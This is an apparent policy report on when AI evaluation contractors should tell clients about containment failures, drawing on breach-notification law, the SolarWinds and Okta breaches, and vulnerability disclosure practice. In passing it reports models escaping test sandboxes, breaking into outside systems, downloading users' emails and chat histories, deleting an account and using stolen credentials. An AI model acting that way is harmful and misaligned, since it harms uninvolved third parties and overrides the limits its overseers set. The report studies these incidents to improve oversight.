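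Much like the billing company, an evaluation contractor knows what happened in its own environment, while the client can better judge what that means for its model. All three laws require whoever holds the data to report a breach without first settling how serious it is, which supports giving clients early notice of a fault. HIPAA's 60-day limit would be far too slow, though. Counted from 27 July, when Irregular heard from Anthropic, it would have ended on 25 September, a week after the last of the four developers had gone public.

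The second step fits less well because an AI developer may have no connection with the company its model attacked, whereas a hospital has its patients' addresses.

### When the clock starts

A deadline of "immediately" or "72 hours" needs a rule for when the time starts. California's statute does not define "discovery", but a reasonable belief that someone has acquired the data is enough to require notice, so the holder cannot wait for proof.

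Under the GDPR, when a company must give notice depends on when it becomes "aware" of a breach. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. A controller that hears of a possible breach can first investigate briefly to find out whether one occurred. If the breach happened at a processor, the controller normally becomes aware when the processor tells it.

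This leaves open whose knowledge counts inside a large company. Rasle (2022), in *Public consultation on Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR*, complained that the draft guidelines did not settle whether senior management had to know of a breach or whether any employee's knowledge was enough. In some companies, he wrote, employees delayed telling senior managers because they wrongly believed this kept the 72-hour clock from starting. That is one person's account, but a contractor's engineers would have a similar incentive and could also delay.

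Under HIPAA, a business associate is treated as discovering a breach on the first day it knew of the breach, or would have known by exercising reasonable diligence. The company is treated as knowing what any employee, officer or agent knows, other than the person who committed the breach. A contractor therefore can't postpone the date of discovery by keeping its managers uninformed or leaving its logs unread. If the contractor is legally the agent of its customer, such as a hospital, the customer is also treated as knowing what the contractor knows, so the customer's own notification deadline may start before anyone has told it about the breach.

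These tests give very different dates for Irregular. Under the GDPR test, it would have become aware on 27 July or soon afterwards, once it had checked what Anthropic told it. Under the HIPAA test, the notification period might have started in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 first got out. If a diligent check of the network logs would have revealed the escape by 31 January, a 60-day limit would have expired on 1 April, before the incidents of May and July.

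It is hard to say whether reasonable diligence would have revealed it. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly. But some of Irregular's tests deliberately include internet access, so outside traffic may not have looked wrong to its engineers. The case against the developer is arguably stronger for the later Opus 4.7 incident. Anthropic found that the model had written in its reasoning that the site had 433 users and that they were real. Anyone who read that passage would have known something had gone badly wrong, but Irregular may not have had access to it.

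For an evaluation contractor, HIPAA's test seems the best of these, provided that the contract spells out which checks count as diligent.

### The US rule for banks' service providers

The closest existing model is a US rule for banks and their suppliers, which applies whether or not personal data is involved. Three banking regulators (the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve Board and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) adopted it in November 2021, and compliance became mandatory on 1 May 2022. *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), published in the Federal Register, contains the rule and the regulators' reasons for it. The suppliers' duty to notify banks appears in nearly identical words in each regulator's own rules, at 12 CFR 53.4, 225.303 and 304.24.

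The rule covers services that fall under the Bank Service Company Act, an older law that lets the regulators supervise work that banks contract out. It works like this:

1. The provider has a computer-security incident, meaning an event that actually harms the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. The cause does not matter, so a botched upgrade can count as well as an attack.
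2. The provider determines that the incident has materially disrupted or degraded its services to a bank for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to.
3. It notifies at least one contact at each affected bank as soon as possible. Banks choose these contacts in advance. If a bank has not named one, the provider must tell its chief executive and chief information officer.
4. The bank decides whether the incident seriously threatens its operations, a major line of business or the country's financial stability. If it does, the bank has 36 hours from that decision to tell its regulator.

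The provider does not have to work out how serious the incident is for the bank. The regulators recognised that it may not be able to tell, since the same outage could be trivial for one bank and paralyse another. They also wanted providers to notify banks that had already noticed an outage, because those banks may not know how far it extends. An evaluation client needs the notice more than a bank does, because an open internet connection in a contractor's test environment has no visible effect on the client, whereas a bank's customers complain within minutes if its website stops working.

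The regulators set no deadline in hours for step three. They first proposed requiring providers to notify banks "immediately", but some commenters objected that this left no time to assess what had happened. Others suggested 36 or 72 hours. The regulators thought that was too long for a bank to wait and settled on "as soon as possible", counted from the provider's own determination. They intended the four-hour threshold to reduce notices about less material incidents. Providers also don't have to send notices about scheduled maintenance, testing or updates they have already told the bank about.

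Providers have to notify only affected customers. One commenter wanted them to tell every bank that used the service, because a disruption can turn out to be wider than it first seemed. The regulators sided with those who warned that unaffected banks would be confused and would flood the provider with questions. This is a sensible reason for an evaluation contractor not to notify clients whose tests ran in a separate environment. It is a weaker reason not to notify exposed clients, because nobody yet knows whether they are affected.

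Several commenters argued that a rule was unnecessary because contracts already covered notice. The regulators agreed that such clauses were common, having seen many when they examined service providers. They still wanted a separate legal requirement for "consistency and enforceability", and so that nobody would have to renegotiate existing contracts. A provider whose contractual notice meets the rule's standard does not have to send a second one. One commenter also worried that small community banks had little power to negotiate better terms. That concern hardly applies to Google or OpenAI dealing with a small contractor. Consistency is more relevant to the Irregular case, since a single fault affected at least four clients, and each may have had different terms.

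The rule looks cheap to comply with. The regulators estimated that each notice would cost about $600, even if staff time cost $200 an hour. They expected around 150 serious incidents to be reported a year in total, across roughly 5,000 institutions. They also accepted that some notices would be mistaken. A provider can correct its first notice if it proves overcautious, and the regulators generally do not expect to take action against a bank that reports by mistake.

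One part of this history counts against a duty triggered by faults. The regulators' first draft covered incidents that could cause harm, as well as violations of a company's own security policies. Many commenters said this would produce too many notices about problems that companies routinely fix. The regulators agreed and narrowed the definition to actual harm. When one commenter asked about near misses, the regulators answered that a near miss counts only to the extent that it does actual harm. A test environment that was open to the internet, but that no model had yet used to attack anyone, would be a near miss.

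The objection is serious, but banks and their suppliers deal with computer-security incidents every day, most of which have no consequences for a given customer. An evaluation contractor has far fewer customers, and a duty limited to faults that were open during a client's own runs should produce far fewer notices. A bank also loses little by waiting for actual harm if the harm will be obvious, but evaluation clients cannot rely on harm being obvious.

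### NIS2 and the UK bill

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for organisations in listed sectors, including cloud companies, data centres and firms that manage other companies' IT. Article 23 requires them, where appropriate, to notify customers without undue delay of significant incidents that are likely to affect the service they provide. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to other people. If a significant cyber threat might affect customers, the company must also tell them what they can do about it and, where appropriate, describe the threat.

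The directive is in force, but it takes effect through national laws. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to pass those laws, and many were late. A company's exact duties therefore depend on which country's rules apply to it.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law. According to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), the House of Commons considered amendments from the Lords on 24 November 2026, and the Lords are due to look at it again on 7 December. The Bill would require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centre operators to identify customers likely to have been adversely affected by an incident, give them relevant details and keep them informed. It would also extend reporting to significant incidents that compromise a system's security without immediately disrupting a service, which makes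 it broader than the US bank rule.

But the provider would not have to contact customers until it had submitted a first notification, due within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, and a full report, due within 72 hours. By then, another client's test could have begun and ended in the faulty environment. The bank rule's order works better for this purpose because the provider goes straight to the customer.

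Customers also need to know that a notice is real. In a survey for Exclaimer, which sells email services and so has an interest in the answer, 46% of 1,000 British adults said they had questioned whether a message they received was genuine. Business Quarter reports that Exclaimer recommends agreeing on trusted channels beforehand. The bank rule's pre-arranged contact is an easy way to do this, and evaluation contracts could copy it.

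The UK government tabled a further amendment on 19 October to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The amendment is meant to inform the government rather than customers, and secondary legislation and consultation with industry would have to follow.

The table puts the main duties side by side.

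| Law | Who owes notice | To whom | Trigger | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Civil Code 1798.82(b) | A business holding personal information it does not own | The owner of the information | Discovery of a breach in which an unauthorised person has, or is reasonably believed to have, acquired the information | Immediately |
| California Civil Code 1798.82(a) | The owner | The individuals | Discovery or notification of the breach | 30 calendar days, with some exceptions |
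| GDPR Article 33(2) | Processor | Controller | Awareness of a personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR Article 33(1) | Controller | Data protection regulator | Awareness of a breach, unless risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours where feasible |
| HIPAA, 45 CFR 164.410 | Business associate | Hospital, insurer or other covered entity | The day it knew of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence | Without unreasonable delay, 60 calendar days at most |
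| US bank rule, 12 CFR 53.4 | Bank service provider | Each affected bank | Determination that an incident has disrupted or degraded services for four hours or more, or is reasonably likely to | As soon as possible |
| NIS2 Article 23(1) | Organisations in listed sectors | Customers, where appropriate | Significant incident likely to affect the service | Without undue delay |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (not yet law) | Digital and managed service providers, data centre operators | Customers likely to have been adversely affected | A qualifying incident | After the full report to the regulator, which is due within 72 hours |

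### Whether any of these laws covered Irregular

The personal data laws do not cover Irregular's case. California's owner-notice rule, GDPR Article 33(2) and HIPAA all concern personal data that a contractor holds for its customer. Irregular's scenarios used invented companies, and the company has said it has no evidence that anyone leaked its customers' data. HIPAA applies only if the contractor was handling patient information for a hospital or insurer.

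The GDPR complicates matters because the models retrieved real people's data. Anthropic reported that in the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model downloaded every user's email address and then some of their chat histories. If copies ended up in Irregular's logs, and the GDPR applied, Irregular may have been processing personal data on a client's behalf without either having planned it. That would raise questions about whether they could lawfully keep the data. Irregular probably would not have to notify the client under Article 33(2), since the break-in happened at the victim's site. The duty would probably apply if an outsider later stole those logs from Irregular.

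The bank rule does not cover Irregular because testing AI models for a developer is not a banking service. If a legislature copied the rule but replaced "bank" with "AI developer", clients with confirmed incidents could make a decent argument that they were owed notice. Someone's information systems had suffered actual harm, and the service had arguably been degraded, because the client had ordered a sealed test and got an open one. Anthropic's affected runs would also meet the four-hour threshold, since they all lasted much longer.

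Irregular could answer that it had not itself "experienced" an incident, since the damaged systems belonged to others, and that it had completed the tests on schedule. A court might accept this. Even if a court rejected it, the rule would not protect a client that had only been exposed. If no model had acted on an outside system, there would be no actual harm, and the provider would not have to notify the client until it found some. The copied rule would therefore not require notice to the clients who most need a prompt to search their own records.

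NIS2's wording comes closer to covering Irregular, but the directive probably did not apply either. It covers managed security service providers, which can include firms that do penetration testing, where specialists try to break into a customer's systems to find weaknesses. Irregular tests what a customer's model can break into, which may not be the same service. The directive also generally exempts firms with fewer than 50 staff, and Irregular is about that size. As an Israeli company, Irregular would be covered only if it offered its services in the EU.

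If NIS2 did apply, its provision on cyber threats would suit exposed clients better than anything else in the table. It requires a company to tell potentially affected customers what they can do in response. A contractor could comply by telling each client to search its transcripts and pause its tests. But the provision covers only significant threats, meaning those that could severely affect the provider's own systems or its customers. Irregular's clients faced embarrassment, possible lawsuits and unreliable test results, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether those are severe enough.

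The UK bill was not in force in July, so it would not have helped even if Irregular were a managed service provider. If it had been in force, clients with confirmed incidents would have had a fair claim to have been "adversely affected". A client that was exposed but had no confirmed incident would have had to show that it was likely to have been adversely affected. Whether it could depends on what the regulator thinks the client was paying for. If the question is whether the client's model attacked someone, the rough estimate of 19% for a client with 10,000 runs is well below "likely". If an open connection is enough to spoil a test, every client that relied on such a test was adversely affected.

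Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, which would probably satisfy "without undue delay" and easily meet HIPAA's limit. It might not satisfy California's "immediately", and whether it met "as soon as possible" would depend on how long Irregular needed to confirm the incident. But if no statute applied, Irregular would have been legally required to tell its clients only under its contracts or more general law, such as negligence.

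### When a victim has to send notices of its own

Breach-notification statutes most clearly cover the companies that the models broke into. The company that Opus 4.7 attacked ran a chat application with 433 users. The model took the email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account. The company's duties to notify depend on where it is based, where its users live and what the messages contained. Anthropic has not named the company or said where it is based.

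Under the GDPR, the company would probably have to report the breach to the regulator. A personal data breach includes loss of data as well as unauthorised access, so the deleted account counts too. The company could avoid reporting only if the breach were unlikely to put anyone at risk, which would be hard to argue when a stranger's AI system had read private conversations. If the messages were sensitive enough to create a high risk, the company would also have to tell the users. A British company would have much the same duties under the UK's version, *Notification of a personal data breach to the Commissioner*.

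The same theft might require no notice in California. The state's definition of personal information covers a person's name combined with something like a social security number or medical details, and an email address combined with a password or security answer that opens an online account. A list of email addresses is not enough, so notice would depend on what people had written in their chats and whether the model had also taken their passwords. The company could also argue that an AI model is not an "unauthorised person", although people at Anthropic and Irregular had access to the transcripts. With 433 users, it would not also have to send a sample notice to California's attorney general, which the state requires only for breaches involving more than 500 residents.

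In the January incident, Claude Opus 4.6 got administrator access to a third party's system and read one person's personal information. Under the GDPR, a breach can involve just one person. Whether the organisation had to report it would depend on what the information was.

The notification duties of the security company caught by Mythos 5's malicious package are harder to assess. The model used stolen credentials to get into one of the company's databases, but nobody has published what the database contained. If it held data belonging to the company's customers, the company was a service provider and may have had to notify each of them. Those customers might in turn have had to notify individuals. A fault in one contractor's test environment could therefore produce a chain of notices among companies that had never heard of Irregular.

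A victim's notification deadline usually runs from when it learns of the breach. If one of the victims that Anthropic reached on 27 July was subject to the GDPR and could confirm the breach that day, its 72-hour deadline was 30 July, the day Anthropic published its findings. California's 30-day deadline would have been 26 August. The third victim, which Anthropic was still trying to reach, had no deadline yet under any rule that counts from actual knowledge.

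Three days is not long for a company to reconstruct what an AI model did in its systems when it had not noticed a break-in. Its own logs may not show which records the model read. The model's transcript might, but the developer or the contractor has it. Article 33(4) of the GDPR makes this somewhat easier by letting a company report what it knows and add the rest later. The company would probably have needed to do so here, since Anthropic's public account did not mention deleted records until September.

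Opus 4.7 also found user accounts on the site with names such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances created. If another developer's model created those accounts, a report to the regulator based only on Anthropic's notice would have left out a separate intrusion.

The EDPB's guidelines suggest that when one processor's failure has affected many controllers, a controller may find it helpful to name that processor when it reports to the regulator. The victim of a containment failure could name the evaluation contractor in the same way, even though the contractor never worked for the victim. The regulator could then ask the contractor whether other companies had been attacked. This only works if whoever contacts the victim says which contractor ran the test.

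None of these statutes requires the intruder to notify the victim. Lawmakers had thieves in mind, who can't be expected to report their own crimes. But an AI developer that discovers its model has broken into someone's system can notify the victims, as Anthropic did. These statutes would have allowed Anthropic to stay silent, and the victims would then have had no notification deadline to meet because they would not have known about the break-in.

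## What SolarWinds and Okta show about warning every customer

Even a supplier legally required to warn its customers can only do so once someone there realises that several of them share a problem. Customers of the software company SolarWinds in 2020 and the login provider Okta in 2023 reported suspicious activity well before either company worked out that its own systems were the cause.

### A tampered update and 18,000 customers

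SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their IT. Its main product, Orion, monitors the servers on a customer's network. Hackers got into SolarWinds' own network in January 2019, according to the *Amended Complaint* (2024) in a lawsuit against the company by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. That November they added harmless code to Orion to see whether anyone would notice, and nobody did. From February 2020 they added a backdoor, or hidden way in, that became known as SUNBURST, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to customers in three versions of the software.

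About 18,000 customers received one of these versions. (The SEC wrote "more than 18,000" in one paragraph and "nearly 18,000" in another.) The backdoor worked only if the customer had installed the software on a machine connected to the internet, and the hackers then chose which customers were worth attacking further. They attacked about 100, or one in 180 of those who had received the software. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* says the hackers were Russian and that these victims included dozens of companies and at least nine government agencies.

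The 100 hacked SolarWinds customers were much like clients with confirmed incidents, and the other 17,900 or so were like exposed clients. If SolarWinds had warned only the 100, the rest would have kept running software that let hackers in. An exposed AI developer is in less danger because, once the contractor closes the open connection, the developer mainly has to search its past records. The case for warning every exposed customer was therefore stronger at SolarWinds than it would be after most containment failures.

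### Two reports that SolarWinds did not connect

The SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, accusing them of misleading investors. Its allegations about how they handled customers' warnings never went to trial, although it quoted internal messages and Brown's sworn testimony at length.

By the SEC's account, a federal agency contacted SolarWinds in June 2020. (It was apparently the Department of Justice, since Brown referred to "DOJ" in his testimony.) The agency had installed Orion on a trial basis in May and found it contacting websites for no known reason. SolarWinds traced the traffic to a part of Orion called the BusinessLayer, which was trying to send out information about the agency's network, but could not find the root cause. One employee worried in a message that there was an exploit somewhere and other cases "like this but unnoticed". Brown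 considered two possibilities, that the attacker was already inside the agency's network or that someone was studying Orion to use it in larger attacks.

In October, a security company the SEC calls Cybersecurity Firm B reported that the BusinessLayer had contacted a website and downloaded a malicious file. SolarWinds staff soon noticed the resemblance to an earlier case, and on 5 November several pointed it out in a group chat. One employee wrote that he preferred that nobody mention the earlier case on a call with Firm B that day, and a manager agreed.

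On the call, Firm B asked whether SolarWinds had seen Orion behave this way before. The SolarWinds employee said no, then messaged a colleague, "Well I just lied." SolarWinds staff blamed a known problem that Firm B had not patched. Firm B replied that this looked like an "unknown vulnerability" and urged SolarWinds to treat it as the work of an outside attacker.

SolarWinds' incident response plan scored incidents from 0 to 3, and staff had to tell the chief executive about anything scoring 2 or more. A security compromise that could seriously affect several customers was supposed to score at least 2, even if only one had reported it and others were susceptible. SolarWinds scored both reports 0, and the SEC alleged that Brown did not make sure the chief executive knew about either.

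An evaluation contractor could easily make the same mistake if it scored each complaint only by the harm to the client that made it. It should also consider how many other clients used the same component, which its staff can look up the day the complaint arrives.

### FireEye's discovery and the December disclosure

A third customer, the security company FireEye (the SEC's "Cybersecurity Firm C"), detected an attack on its own systems, took Orion's code apart and found the backdoor within days. It told SolarWinds' chief executive on 12 December 2020 and shared the code with Brown and others the same day. Brown testified that he needed no further analysis to see that the backdoor also explained the incidents at the agency and Firm B.

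On 14 December, SolarWinds said in a public filing that hackers had inserted a vulnerability into Orion that "could potentially" let an attacker compromise a customer's server. It said it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the vulnerability. According to the SEC, Brown already knew of three customers where someone had exploited it. SolarWinds disclosed the two earlier cases on 12 January 2021, describing them as support incidents that might be related.

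A customer reading the December filing would have learned that its software might contain a backdoor, but not that hackers had been using it since at least May. A customer needs that date to know how far back to search its logs.

### What the litigation settled

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's claims on 18 July 2024. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024) explain in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds* that he rejected the claims that the company's securities filings were false and that its disclosure controls had failed. The disclosure-controls claim rested on the two scores of 0. Troutman Pepper (2024) reports that he thought the SEC's case against the December filing relied on hindsight and speculation, and that the filing had "captured the big picture". The main surviving claims concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website about its security practices.

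The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but it fell through. On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the remaining claims permanently. The only condition, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), was that SolarWinds and Brown waive potential claims against the SEC and the United States over the litigation. In the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025), the SEC called the dismissal an exercise of its discretion that did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

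On a motion to dismiss, a US court generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law, so the ruling does not mean that the employee told Firm B the truth. The ruling also did not decide whether SolarWinds owed Firm B a warning as a customer, because the law in question protected investors.

On 22 October 2024 the SEC also announced settlements with four of the companies that the hackers had broken into, over what those companies had told investors. *Enforcement* (2024), a post on TheCorporateCounsel.net, quotes the SEC's finding that Unisys, Avaya and Check Point learned in 2020, and Mimecast in 2021, that the hacker probably behind the Orion attack had accessed their systems. The penalties below come from the SEC's announcement, which the data-breach blogger Dissent (2024) reposted in *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures*.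 Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* summarises the charges.

| Company | Penalty | What the SEC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | It described breaches as a hypothetical risk after learning of a real one. The SEC also charged it with poor disclosure controls. |
| Avaya | $1 million | It disclosed a breach but left out details that the SEC considered important to investors. |
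| Check Point | $995,000 | It described the risk in generic terms after learning of a real breach. |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | It disclosed a breach but left out details that the SEC considered important to investors. |

No court tested these charges either. According to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*, two SEC commissioners dissented, arguing that the agency was making policy through enforcement and punishing companies for leaving out immaterial details.

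The settlements still suggest that a supplier's warning can create legal risk for the customer that receives it. A publicly traded AI developer that learned of a confirmed incident might have to stop telling investors that such incidents are merely possible. Some clients may therefore prefer a vague notice, or none, but a contractor should not leave out facts to please them.

### How Okta's customers traced its breach

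Okta runs login systems for thousands of organisations. Customers sometimes sent its support staff HAR files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website. These files can contain session tokens, which let anyone who holds them act as a logged-in user. Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), explained in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* that an intruder had access to files in the support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023.

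The password-manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity on 29 September, a day after the intruder got in. Okta thought malware or phishing at 1Password was the most likely explanation. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Five Lessons Learned from Okta's Support Site Breach*, 1Password heard that nobody had broken into Okta and turned its investigation to its employee who had uploaded the HAR file. BeyondTrust, another security company, contacted Okta on 2 October and insisted that Okta was the source. Okta met the two companies several times over the next nine days, and a third customer reported suspicious activity on 12 October.

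Okta was checking its logs throughout this period, but it was looking for the events recorded when someone opens a file from within a support case. The intruder had used a separate Files tab, which recorded a different kind of event, so Okta missed the downloads for 14 days. On 13 October BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for that address, found the compromised account on 16 October and disabled it the next day, 18 days after 1Password's report.

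On 19 October Okta alerted every customer that had registered a security contact and told each one whether the breach had affected it. According to Okta's timeline, Okta identified Cloudflare as the fifth and final target the same day, though the Cloud Security Alliance says Cloudflare had notified Okta of a possible breach. Okta went public on 20 October, and KrebsOnSecurity (2023) quoted the company as saying the incident had affected a "very small number" of customers.

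On 3 November Okta said that 134 customers were affected and that the intruder had used stolen tokens to hijack sessions at five of them. The 134 were about 0.7% of Okta's 18,400 customers, a total given in The Hacker News' *Okta Data Breach* (2023). On 28 November Okta wrote to customers again to say that the intruder had also downloaded a report containing the names and email addresses of everyone in the support system, and to warn of phishing, according to Insurance Journal's *Okta Says Hackers Stole Data for All Customer Support Users* (2023). KrebsOnSecurity (2023) said the report covered "nearly all" support users.

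Okta had underestimated the theft because it recreated the stolen report with filters that the intruder had not applied. Okta's version was smaller than the intruder's file, but when staff removed the filters, its size came much closer to the one in the logs, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Okta says October 2023 breach impacted all customer support system users*.

Many Okta customers had presumably heard in October that the breach had not affected them, then learned almost six weeks later that someone had taken their staff's contact details. An evaluation contractor could also have to correct itself after telling clients outside the faulty environment that they were unaffected, so it should call its initial answer provisional.

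### What only the supplier can compare

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why SolarWinds knew so much more than Firm B. Suppose a customer notices something strange in a supplier's product and thinks there is a 10% chance that the product itself is compromised. If it is, there is a 50% chance that another customer has already reported the same thing. If it is not, the chance is only 1%. Learning of such a report would raise the customer's estimate from 10% to about 85%. The size of that increase depends on the numbers chosen, but its direction does not.

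A supplier that has received an earlier matching report should then put the chance of a compromised product at (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 85%. A customer that believes there was no earlier report should lower its estimate from 10% to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99), or about 5%. A false "no" therefore leaves the customer worse informed than if it had never asked. Firm B still suspected the product, but 1Password investigated its own employee after Okta reassured it.

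The SEC described a similar pattern elsewhere at SolarWinds. In the first half of 2020, hackers attacked at least nine customers that managed other companies' IT, and each time they had working credentials on the first attempt. Any one of those customers could reasonably have assumed that it had leaked the credentials itself. SolarWinds staff, who knew of nine cases, suspected a breach at SolarWinds, but the company never established where the credentials had come from.

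Evaluation contractors may be even better placed than SolarWinds to compare cases. SolarWinds largely depended on what its customers chose to report, whereas Irregular held logs from every client's runs. But SolarWinds staff did connect the reports from different customers, and the company still warned nobody. A contractor should therefore keep all clients' reports in one place, compare each new one with the rest, and require staff to pass any match to someone with authority to warn the other clients.

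A customer can sometimes find the cause of a breach on its own, as FireEye did by examining its copy of Orion. But FireEye could not tell from that copy which other customers the hackers had attacked. An AI developer may not have a copy of the contractor's test environment, though it can read its own transcripts, as Anthropic did.

### Why first counts tend to be too low

The number of confirmed victims usually starts low because investigators can count only the victims they have found so far. Okta's figure grew because staff first looked at the wrong log entries, then found that the logs were missing the intruder's final hours, and later noticed that a report was the wrong size. Anthropic's count also grew when the company found transcripts that its first search had missed.

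About 18,000 organisations received the tampered SolarWinds software, but the hackers went on to attack only about 100 of them. A contractor should therefore tell its clients both how many of them used the faulty component and how many it has confirmed had an incident. It can often work out the first number early from its records of who ran what, while the second will probably rise.

SolarWinds and Okta are good evidence that a low first count should not reassure anyone. But they cannot show how often first counts are too low, and they are weak evidence for how much higher the final figure will be. Both breaches became famous partly because the news kept getting worse, while a company that overestimated the number of victims and quietly corrected the figure would attract much less attention.

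### Customers who notice what the supplier missed

Both suppliers needed customers' help to find the cause. Okta searched its logs for two weeks before BeyondTrust supplied the internet address, then found the compromised account three days later. SolarWinds had failed to find the cause since June, and FireEye found it within days.

1Password, BeyondTrust, Cloudflare and FireEye were unusually good at detecting breaches. All four are security companies, and they were investigating suspicious activity on their own systems. AI developers also employ skilled security staff, but those staff may see no sign of a containment failure, because the damage is on someone else's systems.

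A contractor therefore can't count on its clients to raise the alarm. But if a client finds a new clue in its transcripts, such as an outside address the contractor had not listed, the contractor should search every other client's logs for it and warn any client whose logs contain it.

### When there is no intruder to tip off

In a hostile breach, the supplier has a legitimate reason to delay warning customers, because an intruder who learns of the investigation may destroy evidence or do more damage before losing access. At SolarWinds, the hackers could read the staff's email, so they could have seen an emailed warning. The SEC alleged that they took about 7 million messages from more than 70 employees, including people in the security group.

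That reason does not explain the failures in these cases. Firm B already knew about its own attack, and an honest answer on a private call would have told the hackers nothing. The SEC also alleged that protecting a law enforcement investigation was not why SolarWinds left the earlier attacks out of its December filing.

Warning clients about a containment failure usually doesn't risk tipping anyone off, because the contractor can stop the tests and close the connection, and a model whose run has ended cannot react to the warning. Evaluation contractors also have far fewer customers than SolarWinds or Okta, so one person could probably call every exposed client in an afternoon. A contractor that wants to delay notification should have to say who might misuse the information, not just that an investigation is ongoing.

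Without an intruder, delay is also less dangerous once the contractor has closed the connection. But a developer may still be relying on a faulty test or using the same settings in its own tests. The contractor usually has no reason to wait that it could defend to its clients, so even these smaller risks justify prompt notice.

There are exceptions. If a model is still active outside the test, or has left behind software that keeps running, the contractor may need to contain the model or software before discussing the failure widely. The case for secrecy is stronger when a model escapes through an unknown flaw in widely used software, as OpenAI's models did through Artifactory, because criminals could exploit the flaw before the software's maker fixes it.

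## How software flaws are disclosed, and what carries over to test environments

Security researchers have argued for decades about how long to keep a newly found software flaw secret, and from whom. In coordinated disclosure, the period of secrecy before the agreed publication date is called an embargo, and it is meant to keep attackers from learning about the flaw while users have no way to protect themselves. A contractor can usually close an open internet connection much faster than a software company can write and distribute a fix, so the embargo carries over to test environments less well than the rest of coordinated disclosure.

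### From private report to public advisory

A finder can go straight to the vendor, the company or project that makes the software, or ask a coordinator for help. The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. With its help, as CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains, a case runs roughly like this:

1. The finder reports the flaw to CERT/CC.
2. CERT/CC checks the report and decides whether to take the case. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or its staff are too busy.
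3. CERT/CC contacts the vendor and starts planning a publication date. The embargo lasts until then.
4. The vendor confirms the flaw and writes a fix.
5. The vendor, or another organisation with the authority to do so, gives the flaw a CVE identifier, so that people discussing it can be sure they mean the same one.
6. The vendor releases the fix, and CERT/CC publishes an advisory. The CVE record goes into the public catalogue.

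In July 2026 Anthropic was the finder, Irregular was in the vendor's position, and the other AI developers were its users. No coordinator seems to have taken part. The main difference from an ordinary case is that a contractor has a complete list of its clients and can warn them all before it publishes anything, whereas a software vendor often needs a public advisory because it doesn't know who runs its product.

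### How long the secrecy lasts

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a software flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the vendor has a fix. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a technical standard or a core part of an operating system. It considers 45 days a fairly tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

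Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix, under a policy it last updated in July 2025. If the vendor meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. A vendor that misses the deadline but commits to a fix within 14 days can have a short extension. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the deadline is seven days.

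Project Zero's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. They adopted deadlines because many fixes took over six months and some never came. With deadlines, vendors fixed 95.5% of the flaws in time. The team has no comparable percentage for the earlier period, and vendors may have improved for other reasons, but one company's responses to reports about the same product became 40% faster over seven years.

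In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing that a report exists within about a week of sending it. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that a chip maker may have a fix ready long before phone makers include it in their updates. With an early announcement, phone makers know to start asking about the fix. The announcement includes the vendor, product, report date and deadline, but no technical details that would help an attacker. Willis accepted that it would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose products nobody else builds on. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) expressed mixed feelings about the change.

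The trial is still running. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 reports that were awaiting a fix within their deadlines and six that had missed them. Five of those six concerned Google's own Android or Pixel products, so the team lists its employer's overdue reports as well as other vendors'.

The early announcement is a good model for a contractor's first notice to exposed clients, who are in much the same position as the phone makers. The clients need to know that a fault exists and when they will learn more, even if nobody can explain it yet. The contractor knows who these clients are, so it can send the notice privately.

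The history of deadlines also counts against the way Irregular timed its August statement, which it withheld until "all relevant customers" had commented publicly. That arrangement lets the slowest client set the date, much as vendors used to do. A seven-day deadline starting on 27 July, when Anthropic told Irregular, would have expired on 3 August, and a 45-day deadline on 10 September. Google confirmed its incidents on 18 September, after both dates.

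The comparison is a little unfair to Irregular. Disclosure policies set a date for publishing a flaw, and Anthropic had made this one public by 30 July. The policies don't require a vendor to publicly name customers hit by attackers. By those standards, Irregular owed the public a prompt and accurate account of the fault, but not necessarily the fourth name.

### When some companies hear months before others

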